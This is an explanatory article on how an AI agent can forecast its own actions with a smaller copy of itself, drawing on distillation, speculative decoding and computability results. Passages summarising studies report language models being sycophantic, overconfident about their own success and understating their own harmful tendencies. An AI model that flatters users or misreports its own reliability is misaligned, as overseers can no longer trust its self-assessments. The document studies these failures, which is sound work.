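# Reduced self-models: how an AI system can use a smaller copy of itself to predict its own behaviour

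## What a reduced self-model is and what it is for

A reduced self-model is an AI system's model of itself that takes less computation to run than the full system. The system uses it to predict what it would do in a situation it is not currently in, such as a later stage of a task or one where it has different information. Robotics, planning research and work on language models all have versions of the idea under different names, and most studies cover only one part of it.

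Suppose a coding agent has to decide whether to move a company's billing records to a new database. The move locks the old database, so a half-finished job is worse than not starting. Some hours in, a few thousand records will probably fail a check, and the agent could then investigate them, skip them and carry on, or stop and call a person. The job is worth starting if the agent would investigate, but if it would skip the records, it should turn the job down or start only with a person watching. The agent therefore needs to predict what it will do about the failed records before it decides whether to start.

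Getting such a forecast involves four parts. The *main system* is the full agent whose behaviour is being forecast. It writes a *query*, which contains a situation and a question about it. For example, the situation might be that two hours into a job, the old database is locked and 4,000 records are failing, and the question might be what happens next. The query goes to the *self-model*, which is anything inside or available to the main system that predicts the main system's states or behaviour. The self-model returns a *report*, which might be a single action or a set of probabilities, such as 60% investigate, 30% skip and 10% stop. The main system then starts the job, declines it or changes the plan.

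Each part can fail separately. A query that leaves out the locked database describes an easier situation than the real one. The self-model can differ too much from the main system. A report that contains only the word "investigate" omits the 30% chance of skipping, which the agent most needed to know. The main system can also ignore a good report.

A *neural network* is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its *parameters* are the numbers in those operations that training adjusts. The operations come in *layers*, each working on the results of the one before. A *policy* is the rule, usually a network, that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. A *language model* is a network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by repeating that prediction. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program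 carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back in. A *reduced copy* is a self-model that has fewer parameters or layers than the main system, or runs for fewer steps. Engineers often make one by distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a larger one's outputs.

The value of a good forecast depends on the stakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine contracts for small programming tasks. A working solution earned $1 and a failed one cost $1, so a contract with a chance of success *p* was worth 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, and accepting made sense only when *p* was above one half. The researchers picked tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do the next one. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average,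 while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, and GPT-4.1's profit stayed at about zero through all nine contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better after some failures, mainly because it accepted fewer contracts, but it got no better at telling which tasks it could do.

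### Three ways to answer "what would I do?"

An agent can answer by direct self-report, by consulting a reduced copy, or by running a full copy of itself on the hypothetical case.

Direct self-report takes the least computation. The main system answers a question about its own behaviour as it would answer one about geography, without having to repeat the decision itself. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested something close to the database case. They gave an agent a software task and read-only access to the code, and asked it to estimate the probability that an agent built on the same model would succeed. Over 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 35% of the time, against an average forecast of 70%. The figures were 27% and 64% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 22% and 99% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under the contract terms above, someone relying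 on a 70% forecast would expect to gain 40 cents, but would lose an average of 30 cents if the true rate were 35%.

The forecasts carried a little information. Given one task that the agent would complete and one that it would fail, GPT's forecasts assigned the completed task a higher probability of success about 62% of the time and Gemini's 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Success also depends on how hard the task is, so these figures reflect knowledge of the task as well as self-knowledge.

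In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models (counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately) how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, and then measured how often they did. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation between the two was +0.04, where +1 would be perfect agreement on which situations are worse and 0 means no relation. The models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour somewhat better, at +0.16. For harmful behaviours, the models also gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. So a direct self-report can be fluent, and stable when repeated, and still consist mostly of general beliefs about AI assistants, with a bias in the model's own favour.

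The option that uses the most compute is for the main system to put a full copy of itself into the hypothetical situation and let it act. With the same network and the same input, the copy has the same probabilities over actions as the main system. This differs from asking a full-size copy to predict the outcome. The forecasters in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues were also full-size models, but they estimated the outcome without attempting the task, so their answers were self-reports.

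In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured how far the answer a model imagines it would give can be from the answer it gives when run. They gave two models yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known the person's race and gender. They got the true answers simply by deleting the race and gender from the text and running the models again. The imagined answers missed the true ones by an average of 5.46 in the log-odds of "yes" over "no" for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and by 9.24 for GPT-4.1. A miss of 5.46 means that the odds are off by a factor of more than 200. The instruction moved both models further from the true answers, since without any instruction the average misses were only 1.34 and 3.85.

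Running the full copy has its own drawbacks. Each of the software tasks above could take up to about 15 minutes. A single run also gives only one outcome, when the agent may need a probability. If the database agent would skip the bad records in 30% of cases, one run would miss this 70% of the time. Ten runs would miss it about 3% of the time, but would take ten times as much computation. Somebody also has to simulate the copy's surroundings, such as the error messages from an imaginary database.

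The errors tend to come from the situation the copy is given. Christian and Mazor let models write prompts to fresh-context copies of themselves (full-size copies that see only the text passed to them). Some prompts left out the question, as if the copy had been present for the earlier conversation, and others gave away the person's gender through a pronoun. Blandfort and Pawar ran each model on newly generated stand-in scenarios, the most resource-intensive of their fifteen methods, and the results correlated with behaviour on the actual test at only +0.14. Every run used the right network, but the scenarios were apparently not close enough to those in the test.

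A reduced copy sits between the two, working through the decision with a smaller model. If the copy has a hundredth of the parameters, each step takes very roughly a hundredth of the compute, so the main system could do about a hundred trial runs with the compute of one full run. Somebody has to build the copy beforehand, and it goes out of date when the main system changes. It will also be wrong in places, most likely in unusual situations that its training did not cover, and small errors add up over a long task. If the copy picks the main system's action 98% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, it gets through forty steps without a mismatch only about 45% of the time. A single mismatch may not matter, though, if the question is only whether the agent will finish the task.

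### What the model is a model of

A *world model* predicts what the surroundings will do, and a self-model predicts what the system will do. In the database case, the world model predicts the few thousand failing records, and the self-model predicts how the system will respond to them. To simulate a whole task, an agent has to alternate between the two, predicting an action, then its result, then the next action.

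Theorists can do a good deal without the second kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can hold the entire game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world, which contains her, so she also has to predict her own decisions. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, is like Alexei. It learns about its environment and then finds its actions by exhaustive search. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) defines a variant, Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own stream of actions.

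For Emmy, the separation between world model and self-model is partly a convenience, since a complete model of her world would include a complete model of her. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that "an agent can't fit inside its own head", because the complete model of her would have to be as big as she is.

Self-models also differ in which part of the system they predict. Some predict what the system will do or write, and others predict its internal states, such as what information it holds about the task. An accurate prediction of the internal states doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of the output. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had language models move around small grid worlds described in text. They estimated what the models believed about the grid from the models' reports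 and from their internal representations. The models often held the information needed for the task more reliably than they used it in their moves. A self-model could therefore correctly report that the system has the information it needs and still lead to a wrong forecast of the next move.

The same experiments hint that the gap arises during the model's reasoning. When the researchers transplanted the opening of the reasoning from one decision into another and then forced the model to choose, its choice followed the transplanted text. Editing the network's internal activity during the reasoning gave only limited control over the choice. If this holds more widely, a self-model that predicts outputs may have to imitate the reasoning as well as the starting beliefs, which would make it harder to shrink.

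### From Minsky's essay to robots that model their bodies

The idea is about as old as AI research. Marvin Minsky published a short essay on it, *Matter, Mind and Models*, in 1965, after revising it on and off since about 1954. He defines an object A* as a model of A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B. On this view, a model is good only for particular questions. A reduced copy can therefore be wrong about most of the main system and still be a good model for an agent that only wants to know what it will itself do with some failing records. The definition also requires an encoding for the question and another for the answer, which correspond to the query and the report.

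Minsky then applies the definition to a person or machine, M, which answers questions about the world from an internal model, W*. M answers ordinary questions about itself, such as how tall it is, from a model of itself, M*. Broad questions, such as what kind of thing it is, need a further model, M**, which describes M*. Minsky argues that this series of models need not be endless, partly because the internal model "could be very much simplified" and the model inside that one could be empty. He also describes a program that uses a description of itself to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation, which is the full-copy method in outline.

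Minsky also had a use in mind for the self-model. Advanced problem-solving requires planning how to divide up effort and resources, so the machine needs some way to represent its own goals and resources. His essay closes with a warning that a person's or a machine's conviction about its own mind, however firm, is evidence only about its model of itself. The weak self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar measured sixty years later are at least what we would expect if he is right.

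Minsky gave no technical details and said he could not yet supply them. Robotics has since produced a working example, though it models only the robot's body. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints that worked out its own shape. It started by making a random movement and recording how its body tilted. A program then generated 15 candidate models of the body that might explain the readings, and searched for the movement for which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the program used the new readings in the next round of models. After 16 rounds the robot took the best model, tried out ways of walking on it in simulation, and used the best of these on the floor. When the lower part of one leg came off, the readings no longer fitted the model, so the robot revised it and found a different gait.

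The self-model was attractive because it let the robot do nearly all its trial and error in simulation. A typical run needed 16 physical movements and about 260,000 simulated ones. Earlier robots would have had to do this on the ground, and Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover that tried might "damage itself further or fall off a cliff."

The method found the correct body plan in only 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that chose their movements at random. The robot had no access to the correct plan, but it could compute how much its candidate models disagreed. Across the 30 runs, this disagreement correlated moderately with the models' error (a rank correlation of 0.43). The best model was still good enough to get the robot walking forward consistently, though not quite as far as the simulation predicted.

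A body model predicts what happens when a motor turns, but not which motor command the robot will choose, and the database agent needs to predict its own choices. Later robots learned models of their bodies with less built-in knowledge, including from camera images, and some recent work has applied the method to neural networks. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, had a small artificial network switch off or replace its own components, record the effect on its performance, and learn to predict the effects of untried changes. The average prediction error was 0.014, and it rose to 0.074 when he shuffled which effect was recorded for which change. Using the self-model's predictions to choose changes also cut the average shortfall from the best available choice by about a third, compared with choosing at random. But a plain memory of the recorded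 effects, with no learned self-model, did about as well.

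## Why a system cannot keep an exact copy of itself

A system that stores a copy of itself grows by the size of the copy, so the copy no longer matches it. Suppose the database agent takes up 100 gigabytes and saves a 100-gigabyte copy of itself. The agent now takes up 200 gigabytes, but the copy matches the earlier agent, which had no copy in it. Replacing that copy with a 200-gigabyte one would bring the total to 300 gigabytes, and the new copy would be out of date as soon as the agent saved it.

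Even with compression, a system cannot fit an exact copy of every possible state of its memory into a smaller part of that memory. A memory of *n* bits can be in 2^*n* different states, while a part of it with one bit fewer can be in only half as many. At least two states of the whole memory must therefore correspond to the same state of the part, and a process that reads only the part cannot tell them apart.

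The total becomes finite if each copy is smaller than the system above it. Let the system without any self-model have size 1, its copy size *r*, the copy's own copy size *r*², and so on. Together the copies add

*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r* / (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.1, the copies take up an extra 11% of the system's size. With *r* = 0.5 they take up as much space as the system itself, and with *r* = 0.9 they take up nine times as much. At *r* = 1 every level adds another full-size copy, so the total grows without limit.

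The same sum gives the extra computation if each level runs the one below it once per decision. If each level runs the one below *m* times, *mr* replaces *r*, and the total can grow without limit even when the copies are small. For example, if running each copy took a hundredth as much computation as running the level above it, and each level did a hundred trial runs, *mr* would be 1 and the computation would never end. The simplest remedy is Minsky's empty innermost model, in which the system has a copy of itself but that copy contains no further copy. Such a copy will tend to mispredict decisions that depend on the output of the main system's self-model.

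### Obtaining one's own source code

Some programs print their own source code, which looks as if it should be impossible. They do it by storing a recipe for the text and using the recipe twice. English has a version of the trick:

Write the following, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following, then write it again in quotation marks:"

The part in quotation marks is only half of the instruction, but anyone who follows the instruction produces all of it. In the same way, the program starts with a copy of only part of its text and works out the full text as it runs, in memory that is not part of that text.

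Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can use its own text in any way it could use another text. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states the theorem as follows: for any program *p* that takes a program text and some data *d* as inputs, there is a program *p\** such that *p\**(*d*) = *p*(*p\**, *d*) for every *d*. In other words, *p\** does with *d* whatever *p* would do if given both the text of *p\** and *d*. For example, if *p* returns its first input, *p\** prints its own text, and if *p* checks whether its two inputs match, *p\** checks whether *d* is its own text.

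The proof uses a *specialiser*, which takes a program and one of its inputs and writes a new program with that input built in. Kleene first defines a program *b* that takes a text *q* and data *d*, specialises *q* to *q*'s own text, and runs *p* on the result together with *d*. He then specialises *b* to *b*'s own text to get *p\**. When *p\** runs, it repeats this specialisation, which recreates the text of *p\**, and passes that text to *p*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same theorem to derive John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which builds a copy of itself from a description.

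An agent can therefore have its complete source code without any regress, but it still has to run or analyse the code to find out what it does in a particular situation. Jones looks at the case where *p* is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Then *p\** responds to its input by running itself on the same input, so it loops forever.

Self-simulation can finish if each call gets a smaller problem. One of Jones's examples computes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by running its own text to get 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on down. But each level is an interpreter running another interpreter, so the time grows exponentially with the number of levels, whereas an ordinary program's time would grow in proportion to that number. Jones and colleagues had earlier avoided this by giving programs direct access to their own text and to the interpreter already running them, but every program then had to run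 through an interpreter, which slowed it down. Obtaining the text can also be slow. In one implementation, Jones found that a small program needed between 20,000 and 40,000 steps of set-up before it read its data.

### The time a prediction takes

Daniel Dewey's online post *World-models containing self-models* led to an exchange about whether an agent has time to predict itself. Dewey thought self-modelling was a real problem for ideal agents like AIXI, which no computer can run, but not a very hard one for agents that a computer can run. He thought these agents could learn about themselves along with the rest of the world.

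His main critic, whom he addresses as Jessica, replied that the problem carries over. AIXI makes its predictions by *Solomonoff induction*, which weighs every hypothesis a computer program can express. No program can carry out Solomonoff induction, so it isn't among its own hypotheses. She argued that a simple version with limits on length and running time isn't among its own hypotheses either.

Suppose a reasoner tries every hypothesis of up to *l* bits and runs each for up to *t* steps. There are about 2^*l* hypotheses, so the reasoner takes about 2^*l* × *t* steps. A hypothesis about the reasoner would have to predict this whole computation in only *t* steps. If *l* is 20 and *t* is one million, the reasoner tries about a million hypotheses and takes about a trillion steps, while each hypothesis gets at most a million. Allowing more time doesn't help, because doubling *t* also doubles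 the reasoner's steps, and allowing longer hypotheses widens the gap.

A language model doesn't test hypotheses one by one, so the factor of a million doesn't apply to it. But any self-model that runs as part of a larger system can use only some of that system's computation.

### Lloyd's and Wolpert's proofs

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, sketches a proof that covers every method of reasoning, including those more efficient than brute force. It concerns *deciders*, which can be people, dogs or machines, and assumes that a computer could in principle simulate how they decide. Each decider gets a problem and must answer yes or no within a time limit that depends on the length of the problem and of the decider's description, and giving no answer in time counts as no.

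Any method that correctly forecasts every decider's answer to every problem must sometimes take longer than the decider does. If a method could always finish within the same time limit as the decider, someone could use it to build a contrary decider, G. When G receives the description of a decider, it forecasts what that decider would answer if given its own description, and answers the opposite. G keeps to the time limit, since reversing an answer takes hardly any time. When G receives its own description, it forecasts its own answer and gives the opposite, so the forecast is wrong and no such method can exist. Time proportional to the square of the limit is enough to work out G's answers. For a limit of a million steps, that is on the order of a trillion steps.

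Lloyd applies the same argument to a decider that answers questions about its own decisions, and concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." He also writes that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much computation as making it. Both claims go further than the proof, which concerns only a method that has to work for all deciders and shows only that it will be slow on some of them. A fast method could still exist for one particular decider and the problems it usually faces. Lloyd himself gives an example of a restaurant in Santa Fe where, after much thought, he always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew all along what he would order.

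A stronger result would be that most deciders allow no shortcut. Krumm and Müller (2021) conjecture something close to this in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*. They expect that a machine that can reproduce the outputs of every other machine does so, for most of those machines, by some form of step-by-step simulation. They could not settle the conjecture, partly because it is hard to state precisely without making it trivial or false.

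*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) drops the time limit. Its *inference device* is part of the universe it draws conclusions about. Someone sets the device up in one of several ways, and it then gives a yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, there is a setting with which it correctly answers "does the quantity have this value?" in every possible history of the universe where it has that setting.

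Wolpert proves that no device can infer its own answer. To do so, it would have to correctly answer the question "will your answer to this question be no?", and both "yes" and "no" are wrong. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, and neither would giving the device the correct answer in advance. Wolpert also proves that two devices can't infer each other if every setting of one is compatible with every setting of the other. If a main system and its self-model were two such devices, at most one could be infallible about the other.

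These results apply only when a device must be right every time, on every question about the quantity. Wolpert also shows that for any single quantity, some device can infer it. He scores the accuracy of devices that are right only some of the time on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means right half the time. If two devices each have two equally likely settings, and the settings are independent, the product of their scores for inferring each other is at most 1/4. For example, both can score 1/2, which means each is right 75% of the time.

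### What the proofs leave open

The database agent has an easier question to answer than the ones in these proofs, since it only needs to know whether it will skip the failed records. One property of a result can be much easier to compute than the result itself. For example, the product of a thousand whole numbers is even exactly when at least one of them is even, so checking this requires no multiplication. Krumm and Müller give the physical example of Kepler's laws, which predict the orbits of gas planets well without tracking the gas molecules. Only experiments can show whether there is a similar shortcut to an AI system's decision about failed records.

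The forecast can also be a probability, which can be exactly right even if the main system chooses partly at random. A self-model can use probabilities even when the answer is fixed, if there is no time to work it out. For instance, it might report that the system skipped the records in three out of ten similar cases. Theorists use the term *logical uncertainty* for cases where the available facts settle the answer but the reasoner hasn't computed it. *Embedded Agency* lists this as an open problem, because standard probability theory assumes a reasoner that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

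A self-model that is right in most cases can also save a lot of computation. Suppose a reduced copy uses 2% of the computation of a full run and gives a confident answer 80% of the time. If the system runs a full copy in the other 20% of cases, it uses an average of 2% + 20% = 22% of a full run. The cases that need the full copy take 102%, slightly more than deciding without a self-model, so this is consistent with Lloyd's proof.

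According to Lloyd, there is no general way to tell beforehand which decisions are predictable. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) gives a proof sketch for a related claim, that an agent can't in general compute how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. To do so, it would have to check the size of the error from every possible starting state. An agent can still estimate its accuracy by comparing past forecasts with what it then did, but the estimate becomes less reliable the more the new case differs from the past ones.

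A reader's comment under MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* compares limits of this kind to those on file compression. No program can shrink every possible file without losing information, but compression works in practice because real files have patterns. The behaviour of a trained AI system probably has patterns too, and a reduced copy would rely on them.

### Whether learning solves the problem

Dewey's answer to the time problem also relied on patterns. He proposed that the agent learn to predict how the world changes while the agent makes its own choices, so that it also learns about its own behaviour. The resulting self-model could be approximate. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, an online essay about a question-answering AI, similarly predicts that the AI would reason about itself imperfectly, using its usual models and heuristics, because perfect reasoning would require it to simulate itself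 and so run into the regress.

Jessica objected that this kind of model predicts the results but leaves out the agent that produces them. If a detail of the agent's source code affects the result, the agent won't learn this until it has run that part of the code. The database agent, for example, may never have dealt with failed records while the old database was locked. It would then have no past behaviour to learn from, even though its parameters already determine how likely it is to skip such records. She wanted a model that could derive the behaviour from the code. Dewey replied that he did mean a world model containing a model of the agent, and granted that evaluating it would take "logical uncertainty or similar magic."

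Dewey had also said that the problem was largely solved for ideal agents by *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Jessica agreed that they solve much of the ideal problem, but saw no obvious equivalent for real computers. With an oracle, a weak agent can look up what a smarter agent is likely to do, but on a real computer a small computation has to predict a large one. According to another comment, a theory of "optimal predictors" might fill this gap, but both ideas are tools for analysis, and working algorithms would probably look more like Dewey's proposal.

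By the end, Dewey and Jessica agreed that self-modelling is one case of the general problem of reasoning about computations too large to run. Jessica allowed that a learned self-model might work without anyone understanding why, though she thought there were signs that simple versions would not. Her theoretical argument seems stronger, since calling the difficulty logical uncertainty doesn't remove it. But her argument doesn't include an estimate of how often a learned self-model would be wrong, which the database agent needs to decide whether to rely on one.

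## How a smaller copy is made and how its accuracy is measured

Engineers often make small copies of large networks to save time and memory, and they have measured how closely the copies match the originals. These measurements give a first idea of how often a learned self-model would be wrong, though few of them come from systems that predict their own behaviour. A copy can be a separate network or a part of the main system that also runs alone.

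### Distillation into a separate network

Distillation needs a *transfer set*, a collection of inputs on which the small network learns to imitate the large one. An engineer runs the large network on each input and records the probability it gives to every possible output. The engineer then trains the small network to match these probabilities, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) call soft targets in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Soft targets contain more information than the top answer alone. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. Soft targets would likewise show that the database agent has some chance of skipping failed records, even if it investigated them in every recorded case.

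A network first computes a score *z* for each option and then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of option *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The *temperature* *T* is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. At *T* = 2, probabilities of 99%, 0.9% and 0.1% become about 89%, 8% and 3%. Small probabilities have almost no influence on training at *T* = 1, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of both networks during distillation and return the small network's temperature to 1 afterwards.

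Training adjusts the small network's parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how bad its outputs are:

*L* = *w* · *H*(*y*, *q*) + (1 − *w*) · *T*² · *H*(*p*′, *q*′)

*H*(*a*, *b*) is the *cross-entropy*, −Σ *a*ᵢ log *b*ᵢ. For a given *a*, it is smallest when *b* equals *a*. *H*(*y*, *q*) compares the copy's probabilities *q*, at temperature 1, with the correct answer *y*. *H*(*p*′, *q*′) compares the main system's probabilities *p*′ with the copy's probabilities *q*′, both at the raised temperature *T*. Raising the temperature weakens this comparison's influence on the copy's parameters by a factor of about *T*², and multiplying by *T*² compensates. The weight *w* sets how much the correct answers count.

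Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a low but non-zero *w*. A small network can't match the soft targets exactly, and they found that it helped if its errors leaned towards the correct answer. That makes sense for a product that should be accurate, but a self-model also has to reproduce the main system's mistakes, so its *w* should probably be zero. If the correct thing to do with failed records is to investigate them, a positive *w* would push the copy towards predicting that the agent investigates, whatever the agent really does. This bias would be much like the one Blandfort and Pawar found in direct self-reports.

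In a test on images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When trained with soft targets at a temperature of 20, the smaller network made 74. Some planning programs use a policy distilled like this to simulate possible actions quickly.

A distilled copy doesn't update when the main system changes. After each change, someone has to run the new version on the transfer set and train the copy again. For language models, the transfer set may also need replacing, since the copy should learn from the kind of text the new version writes. In *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained small predictors for two language models, using each model's own answers to the same prompts as training text. A change to the agent's instructions might not require retraining if the copy receives the new instructions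 too, but a small network may respond to them differently.

### Pruning

Pruning removes the parts of the main system that seem to matter least, such as individual parameters or whole layers. The pruned copy therefore starts out with much of the main system's structure, whereas a distilled copy may start from random parameters. The pruned copy usually needs further training to recover from the removal. This training can use soft targets, so pruning and distillation combine well.

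Like a distilled copy, a pruned copy does not update when the main system changes. An engineer has to prune and retrain again, although the earlier choice of what to remove may still be reasonable.

### Copies inside the main system

A *nested* network contains smaller networks that can run alone. *MatFormer* (2023) builds these smaller networks into the feed-forward blocks of a language model, which account for around 60% of its size and computation. Each block has a row of artificial neurons. The smallest copy uses the first eighth of the row in every layer, the next two use the first quarter and the first half, and the full model uses the whole row. Each training step trains only one of the four sizes, chosen at random. The first eighth of the neurons is therefore trained to work both alone and as part of every larger version.

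The method produced copies that were up to 11.5% more consistent with the full model than separately trained models of the same size, measured by how many of the tokens they generated were the same. But even the smallest copy in an 850-million-parameter model had 393 million parameters, because the rest of each layer stays at full size. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) applies nesting to a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model, and a single training run yields versions with 9 and 6 billion parameters that engineers can extract without further training.

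*Early exit* shortens the network instead. In a language model, an output step after the last layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token. With early exit, the program applies that step after an earlier layer, say the eighth, and skips the rest. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) began *LayerSkip* by trying this on an ordinary 32-layer model. On one coding prompt, the model needed 23.45 layers on average to reach its final choice of token, so even a perfect rule for when to stop would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. At one position, the leading candidate was "range" as early as layer 7, changed to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

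LayerSkip therefore skips layers at random during training, later ones more often, so that the model comes to depend less on them. It also applies the output step after earlier layers during training and includes the resulting errors in the loss. *Draft and Verify*, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, leaves out a group of layers in the middle. LayerSkip has the advantage that the full model can continue from where the early layers stopped, whereas after a copy that skips middle layers, it has to repeat part of the work.

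Copies that share parameters with the main system take up little or no extra memory, and a change to a shared parameter reaches the copy immediately. The copy can still stop matching the main system. If engineers retrain only the later layers, an early-exit copy stays the same while the main system's behaviour changes. If they retrain only the full-size version of a nested network, the training doesn't ensure that the smaller versions still match it. To keep them matched, engineers would have to keep training the smaller versions or early exits too. Other researchers have trained networks to predict their own internal states as an extra task, which builds in a self-model but doesn't produce a copy that can run alone.

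### Fidelity and accuracy

A copy's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the main system's, whether or not those outputs are correct. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measures fidelity in two ways. *Top-1 agreement* is the share of inputs on which both networks have the same most probable option. *KL divergence*, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), compares the probabilities of all the options, where *p* is the main system's probability for an option and *q* is the copy's. It is zero if the probabilities are identical, and very large if the copy gives almost no probability to an option the main system often chooses.

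A third measure is the *total variation distance*, ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two networks assign to the same set of outcomes.

Suppose that, faced with the failed records, the database agent would investigate with a probability of 60%, skip them with 30% and stop with 10%. Its reduced copy predicts 80%, 10% and 10%. Top-1 agreement is perfect because both rank "investigate" as most probable. The KL divergence is 0.16 and the total variation distance is 0.2. The copy underestimates the probability of skipping by 20 percentage points, the largest error for a single action that a distance of 0.2 allows. Top-1 agreement does not reveal this error, which is the one that matters most for the agent.

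High agreement can also come from accuracy alone. If one network is right 95% of the time and an unrelated one 75% of the time, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs. A network that is right 55% of the time can agree with the 95% one on at most 60%. The 75% network would look like the better copy of the 95% one, although neither was copied from it. Stanton and colleagues therefore train a second student in the same way from a different teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement with its teacher comes from both being good at the task. A self-model needs the same kind of control to show that it predicts its own system better than it predicts a similar one.

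The researchers distilled a small network for handwritten digits into another of the same design, and the two agreed on over 99% of new images. Agreement was much lower for ResNet-56, a larger network trained on photographs of 100 kinds of object, even when the copy had the same design and size and so could in principle have matched it perfectly. More training images improved the match only modestly, and a larger student made very little difference when the teacher was a group of networks. The researchers suggest two causes. A student that matches the teacher on the transfer set may still differ from it on new inputs, and in harder cases the training fails to produce a match even on the transfer set.

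So a learned self-model can fail to match the original even when it has enough parameters to do so. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports less than 100% agreement between student and teacher in all its experiments. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how often a student agrees with its teacher and how well the student does on reasoning tasks. A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a small model will behave like the large one.

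### Speculative decoding

Small copies of language models are most widely used in *speculative decoding*, which makes the full models write faster. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and normally the whole model has to run once for each token. When the model serves few users, most of the time for each run goes on moving parameters from memory to the processor. So if something else has already proposed the next several tokens, the model can process them all at once in about the time it needs for one.

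In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small *draft model* proposes the next few tokens. The main system then computes its own probabilities for all those positions in a single run. A program goes through the draft in order and keeps each token *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), where *p* is the main system's probability and *q* is the draft model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and replaces the rejected token with one drawn from the tokens where *p* is larger than *q*, with probabilities proportional to *p* − *q*. If it keeps the whole draft, the main system's run supplies one more token.

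The acceptance probability follows in two steps. The draft model proposes *x* with probability *q*(*x*), so the chance that it proposes *x* and the program keeps it is

*q*(*x*) · min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) = min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*))

Adding this up over all tokens gives the chance that the program keeps whatever the draft model proposes. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the difference between them, and *p* and *q* each add up to 1. Therefore

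Σ min(*p*, *q*) = 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

which is one minus the total variation distance.

The database example shows how this works if each action is a single token. The draft model proposes "investigate" 80% of the time, and the program keeps three quarters of these proposals (0.6/0.8), or 60% of all proposals. It keeps every "skip" and every "stop", another 10% each, so the acceptance rate is 80%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program always substitutes "skip", the only action that the main system chooses more often than the draft model. That brings "skip" up to 30%, and the final choices have exactly the main system's probabilities. This is true for any draft model, although a poor one slows the process down.

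If the acceptance rate is α for every token and the draft has γ tokens, each check produces an average of

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096, or about 3.36. If a draft step takes a tenth as long as a full step, the whole cycle takes 4 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.4 full steps, so the system writes about 3.36 / 1.4 = 2.4 times as fast.

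Using a draft saves time but increases the amount of arithmetic. The main system still does the calculations for five positions, and the draft adds the equivalent of 0.4 of a position if it also needs a tenth as much arithmetic per token. The total is 5.4 positions' worth of arithmetic for 3.36 tokens, or 1.6 times as much per token as without a draft. A reduced copy that forecasts the agent's behaviour saves computation only if the main system doesn't check every step.

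The formula assumes that each token is accepted independently and with the same probability, which is only roughly true. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) drops this assumption and expresses the expected number of rejections over a whole text in terms of the total variation distances. One simulated text of 50 tokens had about 16 rejections.

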